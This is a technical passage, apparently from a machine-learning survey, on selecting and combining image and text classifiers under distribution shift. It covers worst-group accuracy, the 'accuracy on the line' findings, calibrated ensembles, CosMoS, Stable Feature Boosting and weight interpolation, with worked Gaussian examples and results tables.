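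Worst-group accuracy and precision can conflict. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men and about 7,530 men who are not blond. Suppose one classifier labels 40% of the blond men and 0.5% of the other men as blond. It makes 72 correct and about 38 incorrect predictions of "blond", a precision of 65%. A second classifier labels 90% of the blond men and 5% of the other men as blond. It is at least 90% accurate on both groups, but it makes 162 correct and about 376 incorrect predictions of "blond", so its precision is 30%.

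Yang and colleagues found that precision and many other measures tend to fall as worst-group accuracy rises, and they warn against selecting models by worst-group accuracy alone. In medical diagnosis, low precision means many false alarms.

### Accuracy on the line

If accuracy on the training distribution reliably predicted accuracy elsewhere, nobody would need group labels to select a model. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that it often does. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and logistic regression to large neural networks. For each model, they plotted accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution against accuracy on data from a different distribution.

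The points lay close to a straight line after both accuracies were transformed by Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. This transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The table gives R² for each line, the share of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data and shift | R² | Models |
|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), images collected again | 0.997 | 1,060 |
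| ImageNet, images collected again | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, later years and worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Rendered household objects, new lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| iWildCam, new cameras, pretrained networks | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, new cameras, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing hyperparameters, training for longer or adding more data from the same distribution moved CIFAR-10 models along the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy. If this held for every distribution shift, the model with the best average accuracy on the original distribution would also be the most accurate on shifted data. The satellite result is the most relevant to worst-group accuracy because its out-of-distribution measure was accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world. However, its groups are regions rather than combinations of a label and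 a shortcut.

Miller and colleagues prove that such lines arise in a Gaussian model. Each class is a round cloud of points in d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the class means by α and the spread by γ, and also moves the means in a random direction Δ. For any linear classifier trained without knowledge of Δ,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy after the shift})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy before the shift})$$

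with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy before the shift has about 87.5% after it, and one with 99% has about 94.8%.

The proof works because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any weights fixed in advance, so shifting the data in that direction hardly affects the classifier. A change in a shortcut violates this assumption because it shifts the data in a direction the classifier has learned to put weight on.

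A high R² is also of limited use for selecting a model, because the candidates usually have similar accuracies. Suppose two thirds of the models score between 68% and 98% out of distribution. With an R² of 0.98, a typical model near 90% would lie about two points off the line. If the candidates' in-distribution accuracies differ by only half a point, those deviations could easily determine which one is best out of distribution.

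### When the line breaks or turns round

Miller and colleagues also report exceptions. On Camelyon17, which tests tumour detection in tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% on the new slides. Averaging ten training runs per model did not remove the variation. When they added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images. This agrees with their theory, which predicts a line when the shift only rescales the covariance of the data.

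The line can also slope downwards. Teney and colleagues used a more diverse selection of models and found weak or inverse relations on some real datasets, according to *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

The Gaussian example shows why the choice of models matters. Its candidates can differ in the weight t they give the shortcut or in how clearly they detect the core feature. A network that recognizes birds better has a smaller σ.

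| How the models differ | σ | t | Accuracy at 95% agreement | Accuracy at 50% agreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shortcut weight | 1 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| | 1 | 0.50 | 92.1% | 81.2% |
| | 1 | 1.47 | 96.0% | 65.6% |
| Clarity of the core feature | 2 | 5.89 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| | 1 | 1.47 | 96.0% | 65.6% |
| | 0.5 | 0.37 | 99.2% | 94.7% |

In the upper half, accuracy on the even mix falls as average accuracy on the training mix rises, so selecting by average accuracy gives the worst model for the even mix. In the lower half, every model uses the best weight for the training mix and both accuracies rise together, so the same criterion gives the best model. Real candidates vary in both ways, and the slope depends on which kind of variation is larger. A test of one architecture trained by one method could show a clear upward trend that disappears once the comparison includes robust classifiers.

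The relation between two groups' accuracies can also be curved. As σ falls from 2 to 0.5 in the lower half of the table, minority accuracy rises from 0.7% to 89.7%. Majority accuracy first falls slightly, from 99.97% to 99.2%, because a model that recognizes the bird better relies less on the background, and then rises to 99.7%. Two models with a majority accuracy of 99.7% can therefore have minority accuracies of 89.7% (at σ = 0.5) and 10.3% (at σ = 1.36). Their average accuracies still differ, at 99.2% and 95.2%, but a validation set with no minority examples could not distinguish them.

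Wrong labels can also reverse the line, so that accuracy under shift falls as in-distribution accuracy rises. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal et al., 2024) attributes this to noisy labels combined with nuisance features, which carry no information about the label. A network can use these features to memorize wrongly labelled examples. If the features barely vary in the training distribution, the weight on them does little harm there, and in-distribution accuracy can keep rising as the network learns other things. When a shift makes the features vary more, that weight causes errors.

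### Whether benchmarks contain harmful shortcuts

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks are poor tests of the harm shortcuts do. These benchmarks change the hospital, the camera or the style of image but leave the shortcut's relation to the label largely intact, so a network that relies on the shortcut loses little accuracy. ERM often has the best out-of-distribution accuracy on such benchmarks, but by this argument that doesn't show that shortcuts do little harm in practice.

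The argument builds on *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a 2024 paper that gives a more specific condition. A benchmark tests reliance on shortcuts only if the correlation between shortcut and label reverses out of distribution or the shortcut becomes much noisier. Benchmarks with such a reversal do not show "accuracy on the line", a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. The paper's later version, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, audits leading datasets and finds that most still show accuracy on the line. It recommends building benchmarks around natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disrupt old correlations.

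A benchmark can contain a harmful shortcut even when the models tested on it lie on a rising line. This happens in the lower half of the Gaussian table, where the accuracy of a model with σ = 1 falls from 96.0% to 65.6% when the agreement rate drops. The line is evidence about the benchmark only if some of the models tested rely little on the shortcut.

Calling such benchmarks misspecified also assumes that their purpose is to test robustness to shortcuts. If a hospital's future patients differ from past ones in the same way as the benchmark's test data differ from its training data, the rising line supports using average accuracy to choose a model for that hospital. It does not show that the same model is safe under a shift that does change the shortcut.

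### Reversed subsets in pooled test sets

A rising line over a whole test set can conceal a falling one in part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for such parts with a method they call OODSelect. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which out-of-distribution test examples each model got right. They then searched for a subset of a chosen size S on which accuracy correlated as negatively as possible with in-distribution accuracy:

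$$\min_{s}\ \mathrm{corr}\big(\text{in-distribution accuracy},\ \text{accuracy on the subset }s\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

Each s_j lies between 0 and 1 and indicates whether example j belongs to the subset. The second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size. The subset was picked using one set of models, and the correlation was measured on other models. The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

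| Dataset | Out-of-distribution examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, objects from a new image collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, animals at a new location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
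| PACS, objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the full set of chest X-rays, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy had a correlation of 0.86, but on the subset of 55,000 the correlation was −0.60. Models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with pleural conditions (which affect the lining of the lungs) and on those with an enlarged central chest area. In Terra Incognita, the subset with a negative correlation included bobcats that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared. The images left out were more like the training data, with the animal centred and in daylight.

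Several checks suggest that the negative correlation did not arise by chance from searching over so many possible subsets. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets, and the subsets found at different sizes overlapped more than expected by chance. When the models used for selection and for measurement came from different architecture families, the correlations changed in strength but the conclusions held. The correlation was near zero on the examples that models misclassified most often, so the subsets are not just the hardest examples.

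The cause of the reversal is less certain. Wrong labels could contribute, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer to a mislabeled example and be marked wrong for it. The check on hard examples doesn't rule this out, because examples that nearly every model gets wrong cannot reveal the effect. Attempts to describe the subsets automatically gave inconsistent results. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in their preprint that the positive correlation "is often" an artifact of pooling, but in the published version they claim only that it "can be".

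Even with this uncertainty, the X-ray result matters for model selection. A hospital whose patients resembled the reversed subset would get a worse model if it chose the one with the best average accuracy, and it would not see the problem in the pooled test result.

### When average accuracy is a safe guide

When the deployment mix may differ from the validation mix, or some errors matter more than others, average validation accuracy is a safe guide only if the candidates that score higher on it also do better on the groups that matter. If the validation sample has group labels and its smallest group is large enough to measure, plotting each candidate's worst-group accuracy against its average accuracy can show whether this holds. If the two rise together, average accuracy can decide between close candidates, and it will be less noisy than the accuracy of a small group. If worst-group accuracy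 falls as average accuracy rises, or varies widely among the candidates with the best averages, the choice has to be based on worst-group accuracy.

When group labels are missing, unlabelled data from deployment can still help, through the models' confidence or their agreement with one another. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compares how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer in-distribution and out-of-distribution. When the networks' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies followed a precise line, their agreement rates followed a line with almost the same slope and intercept, and when the accuracies were only weakly related, so were the agreement rates. A weak relation between agreement rates is therefore a sign, available without test labels, that in-distribution accuracy may be a poor guide to out-of-distribution accuracy. A strong relation is less reassuring when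 all the networks share a shortcut, because two networks that classify birds by background will agree about a waterbird on land and both be wrong.

Without group labels or deployment data, worst-class accuracy is the better default when one class is rare. When the classes are balanced, in-distribution results are still useful for choices that are unlikely to change how much a network relies on the shortcut, such as whether to correct mislabelled images. They are a poor basis for choosing the method, regularization strength or stopping time, because each of these can change that reliance.

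## Combining a shortcut model with a robust model

Choosing one model means losing whatever the others do better. The robust model in the Gaussian example does not use the background, although the background is as informative at an agreement rate of 5% as at 95%. At 5%, a rule that treated a water background as evidence for a landbird would score 96.0%, compared with 84.1% for the robust model and 35.3% for the unchanged shortcut model. The shortcut model fails because it still treats a water background as evidence for a waterbird.

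Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Based Model Selection*, argue for keeping the shortcut classifier and treating it and the robust classifier as experts on different inputs. Their method, CosMoS, and Stable Feature Boosting both need unlabelled data from the test distribution. Calibrated ensembles and weight interpolation don't need this data because they combine two models into one fixed classifier before deployment.

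### Calibrated ensembles

The simplest combination averages the two models' probabilities. A network that is too sure of itself would dominate this average, so Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, first adjust each model's confidence. They divide its class scores by a number T, the temperature, and then convert them to probabilities with the usual softmax function. With two classes and scores of 4 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives the first class a probability of 98.2%, and a temperature of 2 gives it 88.1%. They pick the temperature at which the model's average confidence on in-distribution validation data equals its accuracy there. The ensemble's probability for class y is then

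$$p_{\text{ens}}(y\mid x)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{f_{\text{std}}(x)}{T_{\text{std}}}\right)_{\!y}+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{f_{\text{rob}}(x)}{T_{\text{rob}}}\right)_{\!y}$$

where f_std is the standard (ERM) model and f_rob the robust one. The calibration takes about 500 labelled examples and no data from the test distribution.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on 11 natural shifts, such as satellite images from new regions, wildlife photographs from new cameras, and photographs of objects that the model had learned from sketches. The robust models included pretrained networks with only the last layer retrained and models that did not use metadata such as location.

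| Average over 11 natural shifts | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard model | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust model | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3% | 74.5% |

The ensemble of a standard model and a robust model matched or beat both of its members on 10 of the 11 out-of-distribution test sets. Averaging any two networks tends to help, so the fairer comparison is with an ensemble of two models of the same kind. On six of the datasets, the mixed ensemble scored 91.8% in-distribution, about two points more than two robust models together (89.7%), but the out-of-distribution scores were almost the same (76.5% and 76.2%).

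### The conditional-independence argument

Kumar and colleagues explain the in-distribution gain with an idealized case. Suppose the standard model uses only the shortcut, the robust model uses only the core feature, and their outputs are independent given the label. If both models are calibrated and the classes are equally common, adding their log-odds gives the true log-odds of the label given both outputs, so no other way of combining the two outputs can have a lower error.

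The Gaussian example satisfies these conditions when the standard model uses only the background. Adding the two models' log-odds then gives the rule with the best average accuracy. With σ = 1 and 95% agreement, average accuracy is 95.0% using the background alone, 84.1% using the core feature alone, and 96.0% for the ensemble. But this ensemble is the same as the shortcut model from earlier sections, so its worst-group accuracy is 31.9%.

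Real ERM networks also use the core feature, so their outputs are not independent of the robust model's. For example, adding the log-odds of the shortcut model (t = 1.47) and the robust model (t = 0) counts the core evidence twice, which halves the background's relative weight. The result is the rule with t = 0.735, which lies between the two models on the tradeoff curve. Its accuracy is 94.1% on the training mix, below the shortcut model's 96.0%, and about 60% on the worst group.

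The practical method averages the models' probabilities, while the theory adds their log-odds. With two classes, both give the same prediction, because both choose the class that the more confident model predicts.

### When the shortcut disappears or reverses

Out of distribution, the result depends on what happens to the shortcut. Kumar and colleagues consider three cases:

- **The shortcut is missing.** The standard model is undecided between the classes, so the ensemble predicts whatever the robust model does.
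- **Both signals are weaker.** If both models are overconfident by the same factor, the ensemble is still the best combination, since shrinking both sets of log-odds equally doesn't change which class comes out ahead.
- **The shortcut reverses.** The ensemble's accuracy lies between those of the two models.

The last case is easy to prove with two classes. The ensemble can differ from the robust model only when the standard and robust models disagree. After a reversal, the standard model's output is evidence against its own prediction, so the robust model is more likely to be right in any disagreement. Following the standard model in these cases therefore lowers the ensemble's expected accuracy.

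A shortcut can lower accuracy even if its correlation with the label only disappears rather than reverses. If backgrounds became random, the standard model in the Gaussian example would still make confident predictions on every picture. At an agreement rate of 50%, the t = 0.735 ensemble scores 78.2%, about six points below the robust model. The ensemble beats the robust model only when the agreement rate is above about 67%.

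Kumar and colleagues also tested three datasets where the shortcut is misleading, using group DRO as the robust model. Each table cell lists in-distribution accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Standard | Robust | Calibrated ensemble |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 88.3 / 60.4 | 93.2 / 88.1 | 92.9 / 81.1 |
| MultiNLI | 82.9 / 65.5 | 81.5 / 77.4 | 82.8 / 73.2 |
| CivilComments | 92.8 / 56.8 | 86.3 / 84.2 | 91.4 / 71.8 |

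As predicted, the ensemble's worst-group accuracy is between those of its members on all three datasets. Waterbirds is little help in judging the tradeoff, because the average again seems to be over the raw test images, and the robust model beats the standard one on both measures. On the other two datasets, the ensemble is a good compromise. Compared with the standard model, it loses 0.1 points of average accuracy on MultiNLI and gains 7.7 on the worst group, and on CivilComments it loses 1.4 and gains 15.0. If both models have the same worst group on CivilComments, choosing one of them at random for each comment could match the ensemble's worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, but with an average of only about 89.2%.

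Calibration raised the ensemble's worst-group accuracy from 66.9% to 81.1% on Waterbirds but lowered it from 76.0% to 71.8% on CivilComments. Tuning the two models' weights for in-distribution accuracy is riskier. On CivilComments it gave a worst-group accuracy of only 61.5%, because the standard model is more accurate on the tuning data.

### CosMoS

CosMoS selects a model for each part of the test data instead of averaging. It works in four steps:

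1. Calibrate every available classifier on held-out data from the training distribution.
2. Sort the unlabelled test inputs into clusters of about 50, using the classifiers' outputs.
3. Compute each classifier's average confidence on each cluster.
4. Use the most confident classifier for all the inputs in that cluster.

CosMoS uses clusters because confidence on a single input is noisy. Without clusters, when there are two classes and two classifiers, it makes the same predictions as an ensemble that adds the calibrated log-odds. Consistent with this, CosMoS without clusters and the ensemble have identical published scores on MetaShift, for which the comparison lists two classifiers.

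On Waterbirds, each of the two main classifiers is better on two of the four groups:

| Group | ERM | Just Train Twice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Landbird, land | **96.7%** | 93.0% |
| Waterbird, water | **99.2%** | 95.4% |
| Landbird, water | 76.1% | **86.8%** |
| Waterbird, land | 76.8% | **87.6%** |

ERM averages 96.3% accuracy and Just Train Twice 93.2% when groups are weighted by their shares of the training set. A selector that always used the better model for each group would average 96.8%, with 86.8% on the worst group, and would match or beat both models on each measure. CosMoS could do no better than this if it picked one of these two models for each group.

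Chen and colleagues use average regret to measure how close it comes. For each group, they subtract the method's accuracy from that of the best single classifier on that group, then average the differences over groups. For example, ERM's regret on landbirds over water is 10.7 points if these are the only two classifiers. Unlike the maximum regret used earlier to choose a model, average regret can be low even when regret on one group is high.

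| Average regret, in points | ERM | Best single model | Ensemble of scores | CosMoS, no clusters | CosMoS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 5.9 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | **0.7** |
| CelebA | 16.0 | 6.0 | 7.9 | 7.0 | **1.5** |
| MetaShift | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | **1.5** |
| MultiNLI | 0.8 | 0.8 | **0.2** | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Chen and colleagues summarize this as a reduction of 2 to 5%. Compared with the best alternative in the table, the reduction is 4.5 points on CelebA, 1.8 on Waterbirds and 1.4 on MetaShift. There is no reduction on MultiNLI, which they explain by saying that clustering the sentence pairs did not bring members of the same group together. Cluster size had little effect on Waterbirds, where sizes from 5 to 500 all gave regrets between 0.4 and 1.6 points.

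The regret figures probably overstate how well the method works, because Chen and colleagues measured them on test sets that each contained a single group, so every cluster was certain to contain only one group. They also tested mixtures of majority and minority examples. Averaged over all the test sets, CosMoS scored 91.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 90.7% for Just Train Twice, and 91.0% on CelebA, compared with 89.9% for the best single model.

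The same procedure can help select a model when there are no test labels. Chen and colleagues gave CosMoS six Just Train Twice models trained on Waterbirds with different settings. On each test set, the model that CosMoS selected for the most inputs had the highest or nearly the highest accuracy.

### A confidently wrong shortcut model

CosMoS depends on the shortcut model being less confident where the shortcut is wrong, and calibration on the training distribution doesn't guarantee this. In the extreme case, a calibrated classifier that uses only the background is 95% confident about every picture, including every waterbird on land. The robust model's average confidence is 84.1% in every group, so CosMoS would use the background classifier for all the minority examples and get them all wrong.

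The ordinary shortcut model (t = 1.47) is less confident on minority examples, but its average confidence there is still about 79%, while its accuracy is only 31.9%. CosMoS would correctly assign a cluster made up entirely of minority examples to the robust model, but it would often assign a mixed cluster to the shortcut model. At an agreement rate of 50%, the shortcut model is on average 88% confident and 65.6% accurate, while the robust model averages 84.1% on both. If the whole test set formed one cluster, CosMoS would choose the shortcut model at every agreement rate above about 27%, even though the robust model is more accurate at every rate below 77.5%.

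Clustering can prevent this only if the inputs contain something that distinguishes pictures with misleading backgrounds from the rest. The inputs in the Gaussian example don't, because knowing whether the background is misleading would reveal the label. Photographs contain more detail, and networks may represent a waterbird on land differently from a landbird on land even when they classify both as landbirds.

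Kumar and colleagues found that a model's confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy on out-of-distribution data. On the out-of-distribution CivilComments data, the calibrated standard and robust models had average confidences of 80.1% and 80.4%, but accuracies of 56.8% and 84.2%. When the models were trained on satellite images of land cover from other continents and tested on images from Africa, the standard model was six percentage points more confident than the robust one but about five points less accurate. Choosing the model with the higher average confidence over the whole African test set would therefore have selected the worse one. The ensemble reached 60.8% accuracy, slightly better than either model, because it could rely on different models for different images.

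### Relearning the meaning of a shortcut

Stable Feature Boosting, the method in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, uses the robust model's predictions on unlabelled test data as noisy labels to learn how the shortcut relates to the label in the new domain. It doesn't rely on the shortcut model's confidence.

The method assumes that the core feature predicts the label in the same way in every domain, that it is still informative in the test domain, and that it is independent of the shortcut given the label within each domain. To obtain such features, the method trains one network on several domains and splits its output into a core part and a shortcut part. One penalty encourages the core part to predict the label equally well across domains, and another discourages dependence between the two parts given the label.

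Write x for the core part, a for the shortcut part and Y for the label, which is 0 or 1. The pseudo-label Ŷ is drawn at random with the robust model's probabilities, so an input with a 75% probability of class 1 gets the pseudo-label 1 three times in four. Let ε₀ and ε₁ be the accuracies of the pseudo-labels on classes 0 and 1. They can be estimated without true labels, because a calibrated model's probabilities already imply how often it is wrong. The theorem in the paper states that

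$$\Pr[Y=1\mid a]=\frac{\Pr[\hat Y=1\mid a]+\varepsilon_0-1}{\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1-1}$$

The right-hand side of this formula contains no true labels. To classify an input, the method adds the log-odds from the core part to those from the formula, then subtracts the overall log-odds of class 1 in the test domain.

### The coloured digits

ColorMNIST illustrates how the correction works. In this dataset, a digit's shape matches its label 75% of the time. Suppose the high digits (5–9) were red in training, but only 10% of red digits are labelled "high" at test time. That 10% rate has to be inferred from shape alone.

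A pseudo-label is correct with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Among the red digits, the share with the pseudo-label "high" is therefore

$$0.625\times0.1+0.375\times0.9=0.40$$

Without correction, the share of 0.40 would make red only weak evidence for "low", with odds of 1.5 to 1. Shape gives odds of 3 to 1, so it would decide every case and accuracy would stay at 75%. The correction gives (0.40 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 0.10, which is the true share. The odds from colour are then 9 to 1, so colour outweighs shape and accuracy rises to 90%, which makes the shortcut part more accurate than the robust model it learned from.

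In the experiment, the network scored 70.6% before adaptation and 88.1% afterwards. A network trained on labelled test data scored 89.9%. The table includes PACS and two synthetic datasets on which the best possible accuracy is 90%. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and each style in turn is the test domain.

| Test data | ERM | Robust part alone | After adaptation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
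| Synthetic, features independent given the label | 9.9% | 74.7% | 89.2% |
| Synthetic, features dependent | 11.6% | 74.9% | 88.6% |
| Coloured digits | 27.9% | 70.6% | 88.1% |
| PACS, photographs | 93.0% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| PACS, paintings | 79.3% | 78.1% | 80.4% |
| PACS, cartoons | 74.3% | 73.7% | 76.6% |
| PACS, sketches | 65.4% | 69.7% | 71.8% |

Adaptation raised accuracy on PACS by 2.1 to 2.9 points, although there is no particular reason to think the independence assumption holds for these images. Retraining an ERM network on its own predictions, a common way to adapt to a new domain, lowered its accuracy on sketches from 65.4% to 63.1%. On the first synthetic dataset, where most of the network's predictions were wrong, its accuracy after retraining was 9.9%. Stable Feature Boosting did no better than other well-tuned methods on the Camelyon17 tissue slides, so its large gains come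 from data built to have a strong shortcut whose correlation with the label reverses.

### Where relearning fails

The independence assumption can't simply be dropped. Suppose the core feature and the shortcut are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1. In one case, the label is 1 exactly when both are 1. In another, it is 1 exactly when the core feature is 1 and the shortcut is 0. When the core feature is 1, the shortcut therefore predicts opposite labels in the two cases. But no method could tell the cases apart without test labels, because the unlabelled data and the relation between the core feature and the label are the same in both.

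Adaptation still worked on the second synthetic dataset, even though that dataset violates the assumption. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* suggests that the violation may be weak in the test domain or that a weaker condition may be enough.

In practice, a more likely problem is that the robust model still uses the shortcut slightly. Suppose colour no longer predicts the label at test time, but the robust model still partly follows the old association and gives 55% of red digits the pseudo-label "high" instead of 50%. If the estimated accuracies stay at 0.625, the correction turns 0.55 into (0.55 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 0.70. Dividing by 0.25 multiplies the error by four, so a 5-point bias becomes a 20-point one. Sampling errors grow in the same way, so a weak robust model needs more unlabelled data. The paper calls the need for a stable and calibrated predictor perhaps the greatest obstacle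 to using the method.

Stable Feature Boosting doesn't protect the worst group, even when it works perfectly. After adaptation, the ideal coloured-digit classifier always predicts the label opposite to the one the colour indicates, so it is right about the 90% of test digits whose colour disagrees with their label and wrong about the rest. Its worst-group accuracy is zero, whereas a classifier that used only shape would get 75% in every group. The method is designed to maximise average accuracy on an unknown mix of groups, which can mean low accuracy on whichever groups are rare in that mix.

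### Interpolating the weights

An ensemble has to run two networks. WiSE-FT, a method introduced by Wortsman and colleagues, produces a single network by averaging the parameters of a pretrained model and a version of it fine-tuned for the task:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

Setting α to 0 gives the pretrained model and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The pretrained model is usually CLIP, which can classify images without fine-tuning by comparing them with phrases such as "photo of an apple". Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it more accurate on ImageNet but often less accurate on images in other styles.

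Kumar and colleagues describe the original result as showing that some combination of the two models does well both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. They object that finding the right combination may require out-of-distribution data. Their own calibrated ensemble avoids this by always giving the two models equal weight, and its results for CLIP show how much the two models complement each other:

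| Test images | Pretrained | Fine-tuned on ImageNet | Calibrated ensemble |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet | 68.4% | 81.7% | 82.0% |
| ImageNet-V2 (images collected again) | 61.9% | 71.5% | 73.2% |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 77.5% | 52.4% | 77.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.2% | 40.5% | 52.3% |

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) report in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that averaging models' weights tends to do better out of distribution than averaging their outputs. On five variants of ImageNet, WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of a pretrained and a fine-tuned model, correctly classified a substantial share of images that both models got wrong. On two of the variants, this share was larger than WiSE-FT's total improvement over the better of the two models.

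One explanation for why combining models helps is that they rely on different shortcuts and so make different mistakes. For example, a picture might belong to the first of three classes. One model relies on the background and gives the classes scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The other relies on the animal's fur and gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both are wrong, but their average scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the combination is right. On this account, combining many shortcuts can be safer than relying on one, because each has less influence.

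The explanation applies only when there are at least three classes. With two, models that are both wrong give the higher score to the same wrong class, so their average does too. The shortcuts must also lead to different wrong classes when they fail. In Lin and colleagues' theoretical model, each shortcut has some chance of taking a random value at test time, independently of the others. If both networks rely on the same background, they will give the highest score to the same wrong class and averaging will not help. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that ensembles of ERM models may still depend heavily on shortcuts and fail in the worst case.

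Averaging two models' weights could work better than averaging their outputs because it can weaken shortcuts more. Suppose a feature's influence is the product of two weights, one that extracts the feature and one that uses it to classify. Both models have weights of 1 and 1 for the core feature. For a given shortcut, one model has weights of 1 and 1, and the other has zeros. Averaging the outputs gives the core feature an influence of 1 and the shortcut ½. Averaging the weights also gives the core feature 1, but gives the shortcut only ½ × ½ = ¼. Features that only one model uses therefore lose more influence when the weights are averaged, which helps if the models share the core features and differ in their shortcuts.

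Lin and colleagues found that the pretrained model was well calibrated, but the fine-tuned one was far too confident on shifted images, so its mistakes had too much influence on the combination. They instead used a model fine-tuned with methods that discourage extreme confidence, such as label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full certainty. This raised average accuracy on the five variants by about 1.9 points.

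Interpolation also requires networks whose weights can be averaged. Chen and colleagues averaged the weights of their separately trained classifiers as a baseline for CosMoS. The averaged networks scored 50.0% on both Waterbirds and CelebA, no better than guessing, although the originals all came from the same pretrained architecture. On MultiNLI and MetaShift, the averaged networks still worked. Interpolation may therefore fail for a standard and a robust model trained in very different ways, while an ensemble can combine any two classifiers that output probabilities.

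### Requirements at test time, and whether the result is one model

| Method | Needed before deployment | Needed from the test distribution | Networks run per input | Same input always gets the same label |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Calibrated ensemble | Two models, labelled validation data | Nothing | 2 | Yes |
| Weight interpolation | A pretrained and a fine-tuned version of one network, a value for α | Nothing | 1 | Yes |
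| CosMoS | Two or more different models, labelled validation data | A batch of unlabelled inputs | All of them | No |
| Stable Feature Boosting | Training data from several domains | Enough unlabelled inputs to refit the shortcut part | 1 | Only within a domain |

Whether a combination counts as one model depends on the definition. If one model means one network, only weight interpolation clearly qualifies, though Kumar and colleagues suggest that a single network could learn to imitate their ensemble. The last column matters more for the tradeoff. A calibrated ensemble is a fixed function from inputs to labels, just like a single network, so it can't do better than the tradeoff curve in the Gaussian example. It may still beat both of its members, because trained networks are usually some way below the best achievable curve.

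CosMoS and Stable Feature Boosting can label the same image differently depending on which other images are tested with it, so the limits on a fixed function don't apply to them. The table compares average accuracy in the Gaussian example. "Ideal adaptation" means using the best shortcut weight for the actual test mix, which Stable Feature Boosting is designed to do.

| Agreement rate at test time | Shortcut model | Robust model | Ensemble of the two | Ideal adaptation |
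|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 96.0% | 84.1% | 94.1% | 96.0% |
| 50% | 65.6% | 84.1% | 78.2% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 35.3% | 84.1% | 62.2% | 96.0% |

Ideal adaptation has no regret at any agreement rate, which no fixed classifier can match. But when the rate is 95% or 5%, its worst-group accuracy is 31.9%, the same as the shortcut model's. Adaptation removes the need to guess the rate in advance, though it does not settle how much weight a small group should get once the rate is known.

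Adaptation also takes time and data. A clinic that sees one patient at a time has no batch to cluster, and a system newly deployed at a hospital has to make its first predictions before it has learned how the shortcut relates to the label there. Both can use the robust model until they have enough data. Some shortcuts should not influence the decision, however well a method uses them. Chen and colleagues say that CosMoS should not be applied where the shortcut may correspond to a protected attribute such as race, gender or age, and the same objection applies to any method that uses such a shortcut.
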